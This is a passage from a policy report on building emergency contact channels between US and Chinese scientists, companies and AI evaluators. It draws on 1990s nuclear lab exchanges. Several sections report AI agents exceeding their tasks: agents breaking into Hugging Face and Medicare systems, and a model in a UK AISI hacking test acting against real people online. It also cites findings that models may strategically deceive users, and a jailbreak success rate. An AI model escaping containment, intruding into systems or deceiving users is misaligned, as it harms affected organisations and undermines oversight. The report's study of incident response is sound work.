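Academics keep their contacts for a long time. All four founders of IDAIS were in London for the fifth dialogue, although the United States had changed presidents since the first. Professors can hold the same post for decades, far longer than officials such as Collin Burns, who ran CAISI for four days. The organisers also stay in touch between dialogues. In March 2026, the head of the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to see Yao and his colleagues at Tsinghua. None of this shows that anyone would answer a call at night, and there is no public record of a communication check among the signatories.

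A professor of computer science can explain in general how agents escape from test environments, but needs the company's logs to explain what a particular agent did. The professor may not even know that the model exists. Casper and Mindermann point out that developers use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight, and the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases were both in internal testing or training.

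Even eminent scientists have to ask for information about incidents. In October 2026, around 400 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter calling for the publication of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They also called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). A company that has not published such information is unlikely to send its logs to an academic scientist in the first hour of a crisis.

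An academic without the logs would take longer to understand the problem than the lone researcher in the invented case, and would be no faster at finding an official to take responsibility. The Singapore contributors took part as individuals, and their views do not commit their universities or companies, let alone a government.

An academic could still give B a second opinion. Suppose A's duty officer says the agent was looking for a statistic and broke into the hospitals by itself. B's officials may find this absurd. A scientist in A who has written papers with one of B's advisers could confirm within minutes that agents have done such things before. This would not prove that it had happened again, and the scientist should say so, but it could keep B from rejecting a true explanation because it sounds like a bad excuse.

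Professors have also taught many of the people who now build frontier models, so a professor who cannot see the logs may know which former student can.

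## Laboratory researchers: weapons scientists in the 1990s and AI company staff today

The people who can see the logs usually work for AI companies, and in 2026 company staff were also the first to deal with the known incidents. OpenAI's security team documented the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics, and Hugging Face's own staff fought the break-in at their company. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had first tried closed American models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open model from China instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). If that model had failed too, the team's obvious next step would have been to call an engineer in China, and neither the team nor the engineer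 could have been sure that the conversation was legal.

Like AI company staff today, nuclear weapons scientists in the 1990s understood dangers that officials did not and knew secrets they could not tell a rival. From 1992 the US government let some of them work with Russian counterparts, and later with Chinese ones. AI companies have had to arrange their own contacts with China, which have been much more limited.

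### Permission to visit Sarov

American and Soviet weapons scientists got to know each other in 1988, when they measured the force of nuclear explosions together at test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Their governments wanted a way to check compliance with a treaty that limited such tests. Two years later the Soviet side invited American scientists to Sarov, a closed city where the Soviet Union had designed its first atomic bomb, and proposed joint research.

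Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, tried several routes to get approval in Washington but made little progress until the second half of 1991, as Hecker (2017) recalls. By then the Soviet Union was falling apart, and President George H.W. Bush feared that its weapons scientists would take their knowledge to other countries. This gave the government its own reason to want the laboratory scientists' proposal, which had hardly changed. Physics Today dates the decisive meeting, at which Hecker persuaded Energy Secretary James Watkins, to early December 1991.

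The directors of the two Russian weapons laboratories visited Livermore and Los Alamos in February 1992. Two weeks later Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, flew to Sarov. During a day at the second Russian laboratory, in Snezhinsk, the directors drafted a list of problems to work on together, including joint emergency response. Hecker heard that National Security Council staff declared that the document did not exist and threw it in the wastebasket. Watkins approved cooperation only in basic science.

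The scientists started with physics experiments and conferences on computer modelling. Emergency response was on their list from the first week, but they didn't hold a workshop on it until about five years later.

### What the weapons scientists could discuss

*A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects participants' memories of how the agreement came about. In December 1992 Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist from Sarov, suggested that the laboratories discuss warhead safety directly with each other. Russia was moving and dismantling huge numbers of warheads, some past their certified lifetime. At the time, no agreement between the governments allowed such talks.

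Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, started an interim programme anyway, with $1 million from its own weapons budget. David Nokes, who ran it, remembered that no one in Washington "was willing to say no" and that a few officials at the Energy and State departments were willing to say yes. The State Department approved joint seminars, and the laboratories kept to unclassified subjects, such as explosives handling and containers that could survive an accident. By the end of September 1993, the laboratories had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, and had met several hundred Russian specialists.

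The governments followed in December 1994, when the US energy secretary and the Russian minister of atomic energy signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. It came into force in June 1995. Three working groups, each with one American and one Russian chair, ran the projects. One group covered emergency response. In June 1997 specialists met in Sarov to compare how the two countries organised their response to a nuclear accident, predicted its consequences, trained for it and handled damaged weapons.

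CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* reports more than 100 joint projects over the life of the agreement. Even the fire departments of Los Alamos and Sarov took part in exchange visits, because both cities had nuclear facilities near forests or peat that could burn.

The scientists also had to learn to discuss a problem without giving away a secret, and they had practised this before the 1988 tests. Evgeny Avrorin of the Snezhinsk laboratory told the roundtable that the Russians had worried that the measuring cables might pick up electrical signals revealing something about the bomb. At first they could hardly explain the worry without revealing the secret. Then the two teams realised that the measurement did not need the high-frequency part of the signal, and agreed to filter it out.

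AI companies could prepare something similar. An agent's log might show which machines it had entered, but also how the company prompts and trains its models. Engineers could write a program in advance to extract the addresses, times and stolen passwords and leave out the rest. Doing this by hand at 03:30, with a lawyer checking every line, would take hours, which is longer than country B could wait.

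### How the Russian exchange ended

By 2003 the American side had less money for the exchange and permitted fewer topics. Disputes over legal liability made contracts harder to approve, and Russia wanted a more formal agreement between the governments. The US government became more interested in arms control than in safety. Russia also grew less willing to have American technical staff at its nuclear sites. The two governments renewed the warhead agreement for five years in 2000 but did not extend it in 2005.

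Smaller contacts continued until the Ukraine crisis of February 2014. According to Hecker's *Epilogue* (2023), both governments then refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists and would not let them attend each other's conferences. Washington saw scientific cooperation as a favour to Moscow, which saw security cooperation as a favour to Washington. A deal that traded AI safety for chips would encourage the same attitude.

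Hecker credits the scientists with helping to prevent a nuclear disaster in Russia in the 1990s. But he helped create the exchange, so he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. There is even less evidence about whether such contacts work in an emergency. Hecker says there were no serious nuclear accidents, so participants in the 1997 workshop never had to find out whether their counterparts would answer a call during one.

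The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Russia was poor and no longer an enemy, and the Americans were paying. Yuri Barmakov, who directed a Russian laboratory, admitted that his institute's two motives at first were money and curiosity. Unlike the weapons laboratories, OpenAI and a Chinese developer compete for customers, and neither needs a $12,500 contract from the other.

### The Chinese exchange and the Cox Report

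The exchange with China began with a friendship between Ray Nix, an American physicist, and Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist, who worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978 and spent the next 16 years introducing its staff to Chinese weapons scientists. The Americans kept the contact going through several changes of staff. When Harold Agnew left as director of Los Alamos in 1979, he handed the connection to the head of the physics division, who passed it to his successor when he left to work for President Reagan.

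Both sides understood that the contacts could serve intelligence purposes. Of the five Americans who visited China's nuclear test site in 1990, three had links to intelligence work, and the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. According to the journal of AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the explosive force of Chinese weapons.

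The formal exchange dates from July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up contacts between the weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. He suggested limiting them at first to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, with other subjects needing approval case by case. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes the resulting programme as unofficial. Government officials did not take part, but the programme got its authority from the officials who supervised it. The American supervisors came from six bodies, including the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council.

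The exchange was much smaller than the Russian one, and no American money went to China. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest, in 1998, was a week-long demonstration near Beijing of equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material. Some proposals failed. For example, a Chinese institute that had run nuclear tests declined to join a study of seismic signals from mining in both countries because it feared revealing information that could show how powerful the tests had been.

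Hecker thought the supervision stifling. The laboratories gained permission to discuss a few subjects but lost the close ties with Chinese weapons designers that they had built through visits. This is a real drawback of authorisation, because contact in an emergency depends partly on people knowing each other well enough to speak frankly.

The exchange ended despite this supervision. According to the Arms Control Association, the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox in July 1998 to investigate two American space companies accused of helping China's missile programme. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held details of seven American warheads, and investigators suspected a leak from a laboratory. The Cox Report concluded in 1999 that China had stolen American designs.

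In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist whom the FBI suspected of espionage. Prosecutors never charged him with it, but persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement before trial. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has ever proved the claims of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

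A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. But the panel also said that scientific contacts might be valuable and wanted them assessed separately. Congress and the administration ignored this advice. The exchange stopped, and China cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. Marco Di Capua of Livermore objected that the Cox Report made the meetings sound uncontrolled, and insisted in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999) that elaborate controls had been in place from the start.

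Attempts to resume the exchange failed because the two sides could not agree on how to describe the earlier cooperation. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter stating that it had been legal and mutually beneficial, but Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to agree only to "legal". Hecker learned that the dispute was also personal for China's weapons pioneers. The Chinese public had largely believed the Cox Report, and even the pioneers' friends and relatives thought they had succeeded by stealing.

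Meanwhile John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist, kept meeting people from the same Chinese weapons institutions. His unofficial contact outlasted the authorised one because less was at stake. But Lewis could not have told them what happens inside an American warhead.

### Geneva, July and October 2023

In 2023, scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met twice in Geneva with Chinese experts from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings the following January, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises the story. The participants discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage more spending on safety research. Their long-term aim was to find a scientific way to build more advanced systems safely.

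The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known for its work on Middle East conflicts, convened the meetings. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the participants also discussed policy ideas connected with that year's UN Security Council session on AI and the British AI summit. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part, according to DailyAI.

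ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were all absent from these meetings, which headlines described as being between American and Chinese companies. An OpenAI researcher could have exchanged contact details with a professor there, but not with anyone who ran a Chinese model.

The organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, which was sensible and probably protected the participants from the worst suspicions. But a briefing is weaker than the permission Einhorn gave the weapons laboratories. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any government told company staff what they could disclose, or promised to defend them if somebody later accused them of disclosing too much.

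### Company contacts since Geneva

Chinese companies have joined some later efforts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Beijing developer Zhipu AI signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That September, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu worked with Microsoft, Google and Meta on security standards for large language models through the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy (GZERO Media, *American and Chinese companies set new standards*). In December, 17 Chinese companies signed commitments of their own. Staff from Chinese and American companies also contributed to the Singapore research priorities of 2026.

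These contacts, which are about documents, may introduce a standards specialist at Tencent to one at Microsoft, but they don't give either a reason to answer the other's call at night. The people who write standards also seldom investigate runaway agents. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is closer to what would be needed in an emergency because its members have agreed to share information about threats, but all its founders are American.

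Even American rivals find this kind of cooperation difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies under the same laws failed to agree on testing models that anyone can use, an American and a Chinese company are unlikely to settle the terms for discussing an unreleased one during an emergency.

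The heads of both American companies have asked governments to help. At the Security Council in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding verification and, finally, a global alert system. Amodei's order makes sense for a treaty but is wrong for emergencies, because alerts do not depend on verification and could save time in a crisis years before verification is in place.

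### What stops an engineer from answering

Large technology companies already keep engineers on call overnight to fix their own systems, so reaching one is easier than getting information from them. If B's duty officer calls an engineer at the company in country A, the engineer can see the agent in the logs, but the engineer's employment contract almost certainly forbids reading them out to a foreign official. The logs belong to the company and may contain customers' data and details of an unreleased model. The company can waive its own rules in advance, but it would still be bound by its promises to customers.

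Export law is harder to deal with, because it can apply to an explanation as well as to a chip. The best warning is the case of Loral and Hughes, the two space companies that prompted the Cox inquiry. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with a Loral satellite on board. Loral's engineers helped review the failure, and the US government accused the company of sharing the findings with China without a licence. Loral paid a $14 million fine in 2002, and Hughes paid $32 million. The offence was helping a foreign partner understand an accident, and an engineer who explains how an agent got past B's defences could be doing something similar.

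A Chinese engineer faces similar legal restrictions. China's data security law requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to foreign police or courts. Its 2021 rules on software flaws also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. An engineer who warned a foreign hospital about the flaw that let an agent in might break those rules, even if the warning was meant to prevent deaths.

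Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle than companies fear. It exists to stop rivals from fixing prices or dividing up markets, and the US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. The legal risk is greater when companies discuss slowing down together or delaying a release. A call about one agent can avoid those subjects if the participants know to do so.

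Staff turnover can also disrupt contacts. An engineer who moves to a competitor loses access to the former employer's logs, so a foreign contact who calls that engineer will reach someone who can no longer help. Los Alamos solved this problem by passing the Chinese connection from one physics division head to the next. AI companies could likewise assign the contact to a post.

The remaining obstacle is the fear of looking like a spy. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how the talks that produced the incident channel took place amid accusations of AI theft. An engineer at an American company who grew up in China might be the best person to explain a problem to Beijing, but Wen Ho Lee's case gives that engineer good reason to let someone else take the call. Engineers in China have reason to worry too, since even officials there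 risk suspicion if they speak to foreigners too early.

### What a government would have to authorise

A general statement that companies may cooperate in emergencies would not be enough for a cautious engineer, or for the engineer's lawyer. The permission would have to cover these points before the phone rang:

- *The people.* It should name posts at each company, with a deputy for each, and the foreign desk they may speak to. Each side needs a way to check that the caller is genuine, since a criminal would also love to hear how the agent got in.
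- *The trigger.* A's duty officer should be able to activate the permission in minutes, on a credible report that the company's agent has entered a system in B. It might last 72 hours unless somebody renews it.
- *The facts.* The engineer may identify the agent and its task, list the machines it reached and the passwords it took, and explain how to stop it. The engineer may also describe the flaw it used, if B needs that to keep it out. The model's weights (the numbers that make it work), training methods and other customers' data stay private.
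- *The law.* The facts on the list need an export licence, issued beforehand, and a Chinese engineer needs the equivalent approvals. In the United States the Commerce Department could grant such a licence, but full protection from private lawsuits would take an act of Congress. In 2015 Congress gave companies some protection of this kind for sharing technical signs of cyberattacks at home.
- *The limits.* The engineer explains and does not promise. An official on the same call makes any undertaking about when the agent will stop, and says whether the government ordered the intrusion.
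- *The record.* Both sides keep a recording, and the company reports the call to its own government within a day. The government states in advance that calls within these rules are lawful and in the national interest.

The last sentence of that list is close to what the Chinese general asked for and never got. It is much easier to write before anyone has been accused of anything. It would not have silenced the Cox committee, which had real espionage to investigate, but an engineer could show it to an investigator.

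Pairing the engineer with an official creates a difficulty on the Chinese side. When Hecker was planning his visit in 1994, Yang Fujia advised him to come either as a scientist, who could deal directly with the weapons academy, or as an official, who had to go through the defence science commission in Beijing. "No mixing," Yang added. The academy's director could approve contacts with foreign scientists himself but needed permission from above for contacts involving foreign officials. If similar habits persist, a joint call from an American engineer and an American diplomat could take longer to answer than a call from either alone. To avoid this delay, Beijing would have to approve mixed calls in advance, and a communication check should include one.

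American companies already have voluntary agreements with CAISI on testing their models, and the permission could be an annex to those. Waiting for a full treaty would be a mistake. The warhead agreement came into force two and a half years after Ilkaev's suggestion in December 1992, but the laboratories were meeting within seven months, with a few officials' approval and a list of unclassified subjects. Six Americans went to the first meeting, in a conference room borrowed from an institute of metal physics.

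## Government AI evaluators: joint tests and the search for a Chinese counterpart

Government evaluators avoid some of the difficulties that stop company engineers from answering. Discussing models is part of their job, and companies have already agreed to show them systems that other outsiders cannot see. They also work for the same government as the people who brief ministers. These advantages make them attractive as emergency contacts. The United States has such a body, but China so far has only candidates for the role.

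Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can hack by testing them on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise that tested seven models on two ranges over 122 runs. Developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, since otherwise the test would mostly measure the filters. Testing lets the company fix problems before it releases a model, and gives ministers an assessment of the model's abilities from someone other than its developer.

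If a model escaped, evaluators who had already tested it would know roughly what it could do and whom to call at the company. They would still need the company's logs to find out what it had done.

### A network of evaluators without China

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them and had no such institute at the time.

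In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name describes the members' joint work fairly well, since it largely consists of finding out why their tests produce different results.

Government AI evaluators have run three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a text it was given. Small differences in testing method changed the scores.

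In the second exercise, in early 2025, the teams tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. They translated requests for help with harms such as violent crime and breaches of privacy, and checked whether the models refused. Safeguards that worked in one language were sometimes weaker in another. People and an AI model both graded the answers, and their grades sometimes differed.

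The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they paid less attention to how well each model did. The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not on the published list of participants in the third.

Before comparing results, the teams had to agree on which version of a model to use, how to word and translate the questions, how many attempts to allow and what counted as a failure. Tests of agents also need rules on which tools an agent may use and when to stop it.

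Allies can treat a disagreement over test scores as a problem to solve, but rivals might see it as deception. If a Chinese team reported that a model had refused to help with a weapon, and an American team reported that it had agreed, somebody in each capital would suspect the other side of cheating, when the cause might be a loose translation. Resolving a few minor discrepancies in peacetime would give both teams practice at considering innocent explanations first.

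### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) dates its first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to 2024 and the other three to May 2026. Asia Society considers CAISI's regular work with these companies' staff unique within the American government. In an emergency, CAISI could reach the right engineer in one call. But if the emergency involved an agent from any other developer, CAISI would first have to establish contact with that developer's staff.

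CAISI has had an unsettled year. After the White House pushed out Collin Burns in April, the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, to replace him. Asia Society writes that in June administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily while agencies implemented the new executive order.

It is unclear how much of a role that order leaves for CAISI. Tanner and colleagues point out that it puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber defence agency in the lead, gives NIST only a consultative role, and does not directly mention testing. The early access it gives the government might feed into CAISI's evaluations or run separately from them. Asia Society describes a somewhat larger role for CAISI, saying that the security agencies will coordinate with it on a classified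 benchmark for hacking ability. Both accounts could be right, since CAISI could do much of the technical work on the benchmark without deciding what happens when a model exceeds it.

The pause in publication could also affect contacts with China. A public evaluation is the easiest thing to share with a rival, because a Chinese engineer can read it without anyone's permission. If CAISI cannot tell the American public what it found, its staff will probably not feel free to discuss it with Chinese counterparts.

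Some of CAISI's past work may also make Beijing wary of it. Asia Society thinks CAISI is an awkward diplomatic partner because its assessments of Chinese companies' models can become political. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, cites American government research on one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time when tested with a standard trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for similar American systems. A Chinese official might see this finding as promoting American products, though a Chinese safety researcher might find it useful.

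### Who would answer in China?

The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. Its backers include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who both take part in the scientists' dialogues. The association is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, although foreigners sometimes treat it as China's version of CAISI. Several of its members do test models or have the expertise to do so.

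| Body | Relevant work | Difficulty as a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (member) | Tested 18 models for seven kinds of severe risk in July 2025 | Develops AI itself and has no power over other companies |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (member) | Is building up its ability to evaluate models | Is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, CAICT (member) | Works on testing and standards | Cannot direct the security services |
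| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (not on Asia Society's list of members) | Studies AI safety under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Dates only from February 2025 and has no formal negotiating power |

The Shanghai laboratory's tests are the best public evidence that China has people who could hold a technical conversation with CAISI. The laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of the 18 models, and signs that several might strategically deceive their users. American developers have reported similar problems, according to the Foreign Affairs essay.

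China also has an official vocabulary for severe risks. Asia Society describes a safety framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national computer emergency team updated in September 2025. The framework grades risks and covers hacking, weapons misuse and loss of control. An American evaluator could use it to learn how a Chinese colleague is likely to classify an escaped AI agent.

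Asia Society worries that formal counterparts will be hard to name because the American evaluator is an agency and the Chinese one is a network. It hopes that official talks will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few members and give them real authority. That would help a great deal with setting common thresholds, but an emergency contact could start with less. Neither CAISI nor the Chinese network can order a company to do anything, so both countries would need to put an official with that power on the rota beside the evaluator. In China, someone from the Shanghai laboratory could explain the model while someone from CAICT, which has ties to the industry ministry, looked for the official.

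A more basic difficulty is that the two sides may never have met. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at international meetings they both attended. Changing that would not require a new institution or a treaty.

### A British test that went wrong

The best recent example of an evaluator handling an incident across a border involves two allies. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the Claude models, had gone beyond its task and taken action against real people and organisations on the internet. The staff running the test began reviewing its activity within minutes, and within an hour AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun on 25 July, so nearly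 all of the delay came before anyone noticed, as it had at OpenAI.

AISI then told GitHub, the code-sharing platform that the model had used. They worked together to remove what the model had left there and to notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties, and published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Anthropic said that day that it looked forward to working with AISI and would carry out its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Unfortunately, AISI's account does not give the time when it first told Anthropic. A good contact between evaluators and developers would shorten the delay between discovering an incident and telling the developer.

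The test had run on AISI's computers, so AISI held the transcripts, which recorded what the model had written and done. Anthropic had built the model but needed AISI's agreement to study the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had an in-depth analysis under way at the end of August. Its separate review of AISI's transcripts was still pending in September, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

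*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms that AISI and Anthropic agreed. A few researchers on each side could study the complete transcripts, and a larger group could see redacted versions. The two teams discussed their findings but wrote separate reports. AISI's investigation and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) both came out on 23 October, 87 days after the alarm. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models and investigates incidents, so it can review the case.

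Anthropic went further in a separate set of incidents involving its own tests. It explained in September that its agreement with METR, which initially ran for eight weeks, let its employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. An engineer would want similar written permission before talking to a foreign evaluator, although METR is a private organisation and the terms took time to negotiate.

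Stopping the model took an hour, but explaining its behaviour took twelve weeks. When AISI published its first account, it still could not say how far the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. Country B should therefore expect an evaluator to identify the model and say whether it is still running quite early, but it would be unwise to make peace depend on knowing why the model acted as it did.

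The case is weaker evidence about contact between governments. AISI was dealing with a foreign company, and CAISI plays no part in AISI's account. AISI and Anthropic already had a working relationship, there was no armed conflict, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI could also end the runs itself because it controlled the machines, which CAISI could not do with an agent on a company's computers.

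The relationship was not entirely secure, either. In early September, Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that only American organisations had access, and that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

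The joint work on the July incident continued anyway. By the time Järviniemi and colleagues finished their investigation, they had also been able to run experiments on Mythos 5.1. This suggests that people investigating a particular incident may keep cooperating when more general access is in doubt. Anthropic had its own reasons to want an explanation, and a Chinese developer might too if its agent had just caused an embarrassing incident.

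A test that went wrong could be far more dangerous between rivals. Suppose CAISI downloaded a Chinese model to test its hacking ability and left the internet connection open, and the model broke into a hospital's computers in Chengdu. China would trace the attack to a US government computer. The Americans would have the logs, but the engineers who best understood the model would be in China, so the two countries' evaluators would urgently need a direct way to contact each other.

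### What rivals could exchange, step by step

A sensible first subject would be how to keep an AI agent from escaping during a test. AISI has already published its main lessons, which are to justify internet access each time, watch the test as it runs, and check that the agent can solve the task as intended. Anyone in Beijing can use this advice, and it is hard to see how that could harm Britain.

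The Foreign Affairs essay suggests that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not the details of what they find. They could compare ways of organising a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, without revealing the tricks that worked. The table ranks possible exchanges roughly from safest to riskiest.

| Exchange | What it could teach | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
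| Terms and risk categories | Whether both sides mean the same thing by "loss of control" | Very little, since much is already public |
| Safe testing procedures | How to contain an agent and when to stop a test | Weak points in a country's own test sites |
| The same harmless test on a model anyone can download | Why two teams get different scores | Techniques for getting more out of a model, if a team explains a high score |
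| Results for closed or unreleased models | What a rival's systems can do | Abilities worth stealing and weaknesses worth attacking |
| Records of a real incident | What an agent reached and how to stop it | The software flaw it used, and details of the model |
| Dangerous test material and successful tricks | How to find the worst abilities | Direct help with weapons or with improving a model |
| Access to the model | Whether the developer's claims are true | Outputs for training an imitation or, with the weights, the model itself |

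The essay's example from biology shows how the rule would work. To test whether a model helps people make a dangerous compound, evaluators can put researchers with different levels of experience in a secure laboratory and compare what they achieve using the model with what they could do using published literature alone. The two countries could share the study's safety rules and the harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones. They would withhold the biological details and the methods experts used to get help from the model.

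This is a good rule for most purposes, but the line between method and content is blurrier than the essay suggests. For instance, the essay proposes that the two countries discuss using AI models in place of human experts on red teams. A detailed account of how to build an automated attacker would be a method, but it would also give the other country a fairly good start on building one. Someone with technical knowledge would have to decide such cases one at a time.

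*America and China Can Make AI Safer* also recommends sharing work on safeguards that sit outside a model, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do. The two sides can discuss these without revealing how a model was built. Safeguards that depend on a model's inner workings would stay off the agenda.

Of the items in the table, the record of a real incident is the one country B would want in an emergency at 03:30, but it is fairly risky to share. The AISI arrangement offers a partial solution. Rival evaluators could agree beforehand on what to remove from a transcript, then exchange only the redacted version in the first hours. A few people might see the rest later, perhaps at an evaluator in a third country that both governments trusted. Finding such a country could take longer than writing the redaction rules.

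### Reciprocity and the fear of losing technology

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects to a risk framework set by the United States alone and wants any exchange to be reciprocal. According to AI Safety China, the exchange she has in mind would cover incident reporting and methods for model evaluation and red-teaming.

Her demand reflects a real imbalance. American evaluators can download many leading Chinese models, test them as they please and publish embarrassing scores. Chinese evaluators cannot examine the most capable American models in the same way, because those models are closed. If CAISI presented results on DeepSeek and offered nothing about OpenAI, the Chinese side would have good reason to call it an inspection.

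One reply is that Chinese developers chose to release their models, which does not oblige American companies to do the same. This is true but unlikely to persuade anyone in Beijing. A more useful reply is that the two sides can share the work equally without having equal access to each other's models. Each could write half of the test questions, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams each proposed terms for their glossary, and then run the full set on its own country's models.

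Many Americans fear that safety testing would become a route for technology transfer. Chinese companies have already trained models on the outputs of American ones, and an evaluator with generous access could collect a great many. According to Asia Society, the Commerce Department used export rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a separate concern that foreign adversaries and others might get around the model's safeguards. Access later resumed, but a Chinese laboratory has very little chance of seeing the newest American models if a British government body cannot count on seeing them.

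This is a strong argument against sharing access to models but a weak one against the first few steps in the table. Comparing containment procedures or testing an already public model requires no access to secrets. The two governments also don't need to assess each other's models to agree on how an evaluator would report an escaped one, although Chinese researchers are right that outsiders cannot properly assess a closed model without using it.

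Beijing might still not believe CAISI if it ran a Chinese test on an American model and reported only that the model had passed. Earlier work on public models would help a little, because each side would have been able to check whether the other reported results honestly, but it could not rule out a lie about a model that mattered more.

The Chinese side has its own suspicions. Asia Society notes that American AI labs' close cooperation with their government encourages Beijing to see them as part of the national security state. The June order will do little to change that view, because the National Security Agency is among its lead agencies. A Chinese evaluator who contacts CAISI may reasonably wonder whether US intelligence is listening.

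The Foreign Affairs essay suggests that Britain could use AISI's expertise to talk to both powers. AISI would be well suited to explaining containment, which it learned about through difficult experience. It would be less suited to passing sensitive information between them, since it depends on American companies for access to their models and could lose more of that access if they thought their secrets might reach Beijing. Singapore may be easier for both sides to accept, as it has led joint tests and hosted Chinese and American scientists.

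### What the two governments have said

Washington has been the more specific of the two governments, because Bessent named testing before release as a subject for exchange in his November speech. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to the Straits Times, and did not say who would conduct the exchanges. The Treasury leads the talks with China and is one of the agencies in charge of the June framework, so Bessent is in a good position to bring CAISI into the talks, though nothing public shows that he has done so.

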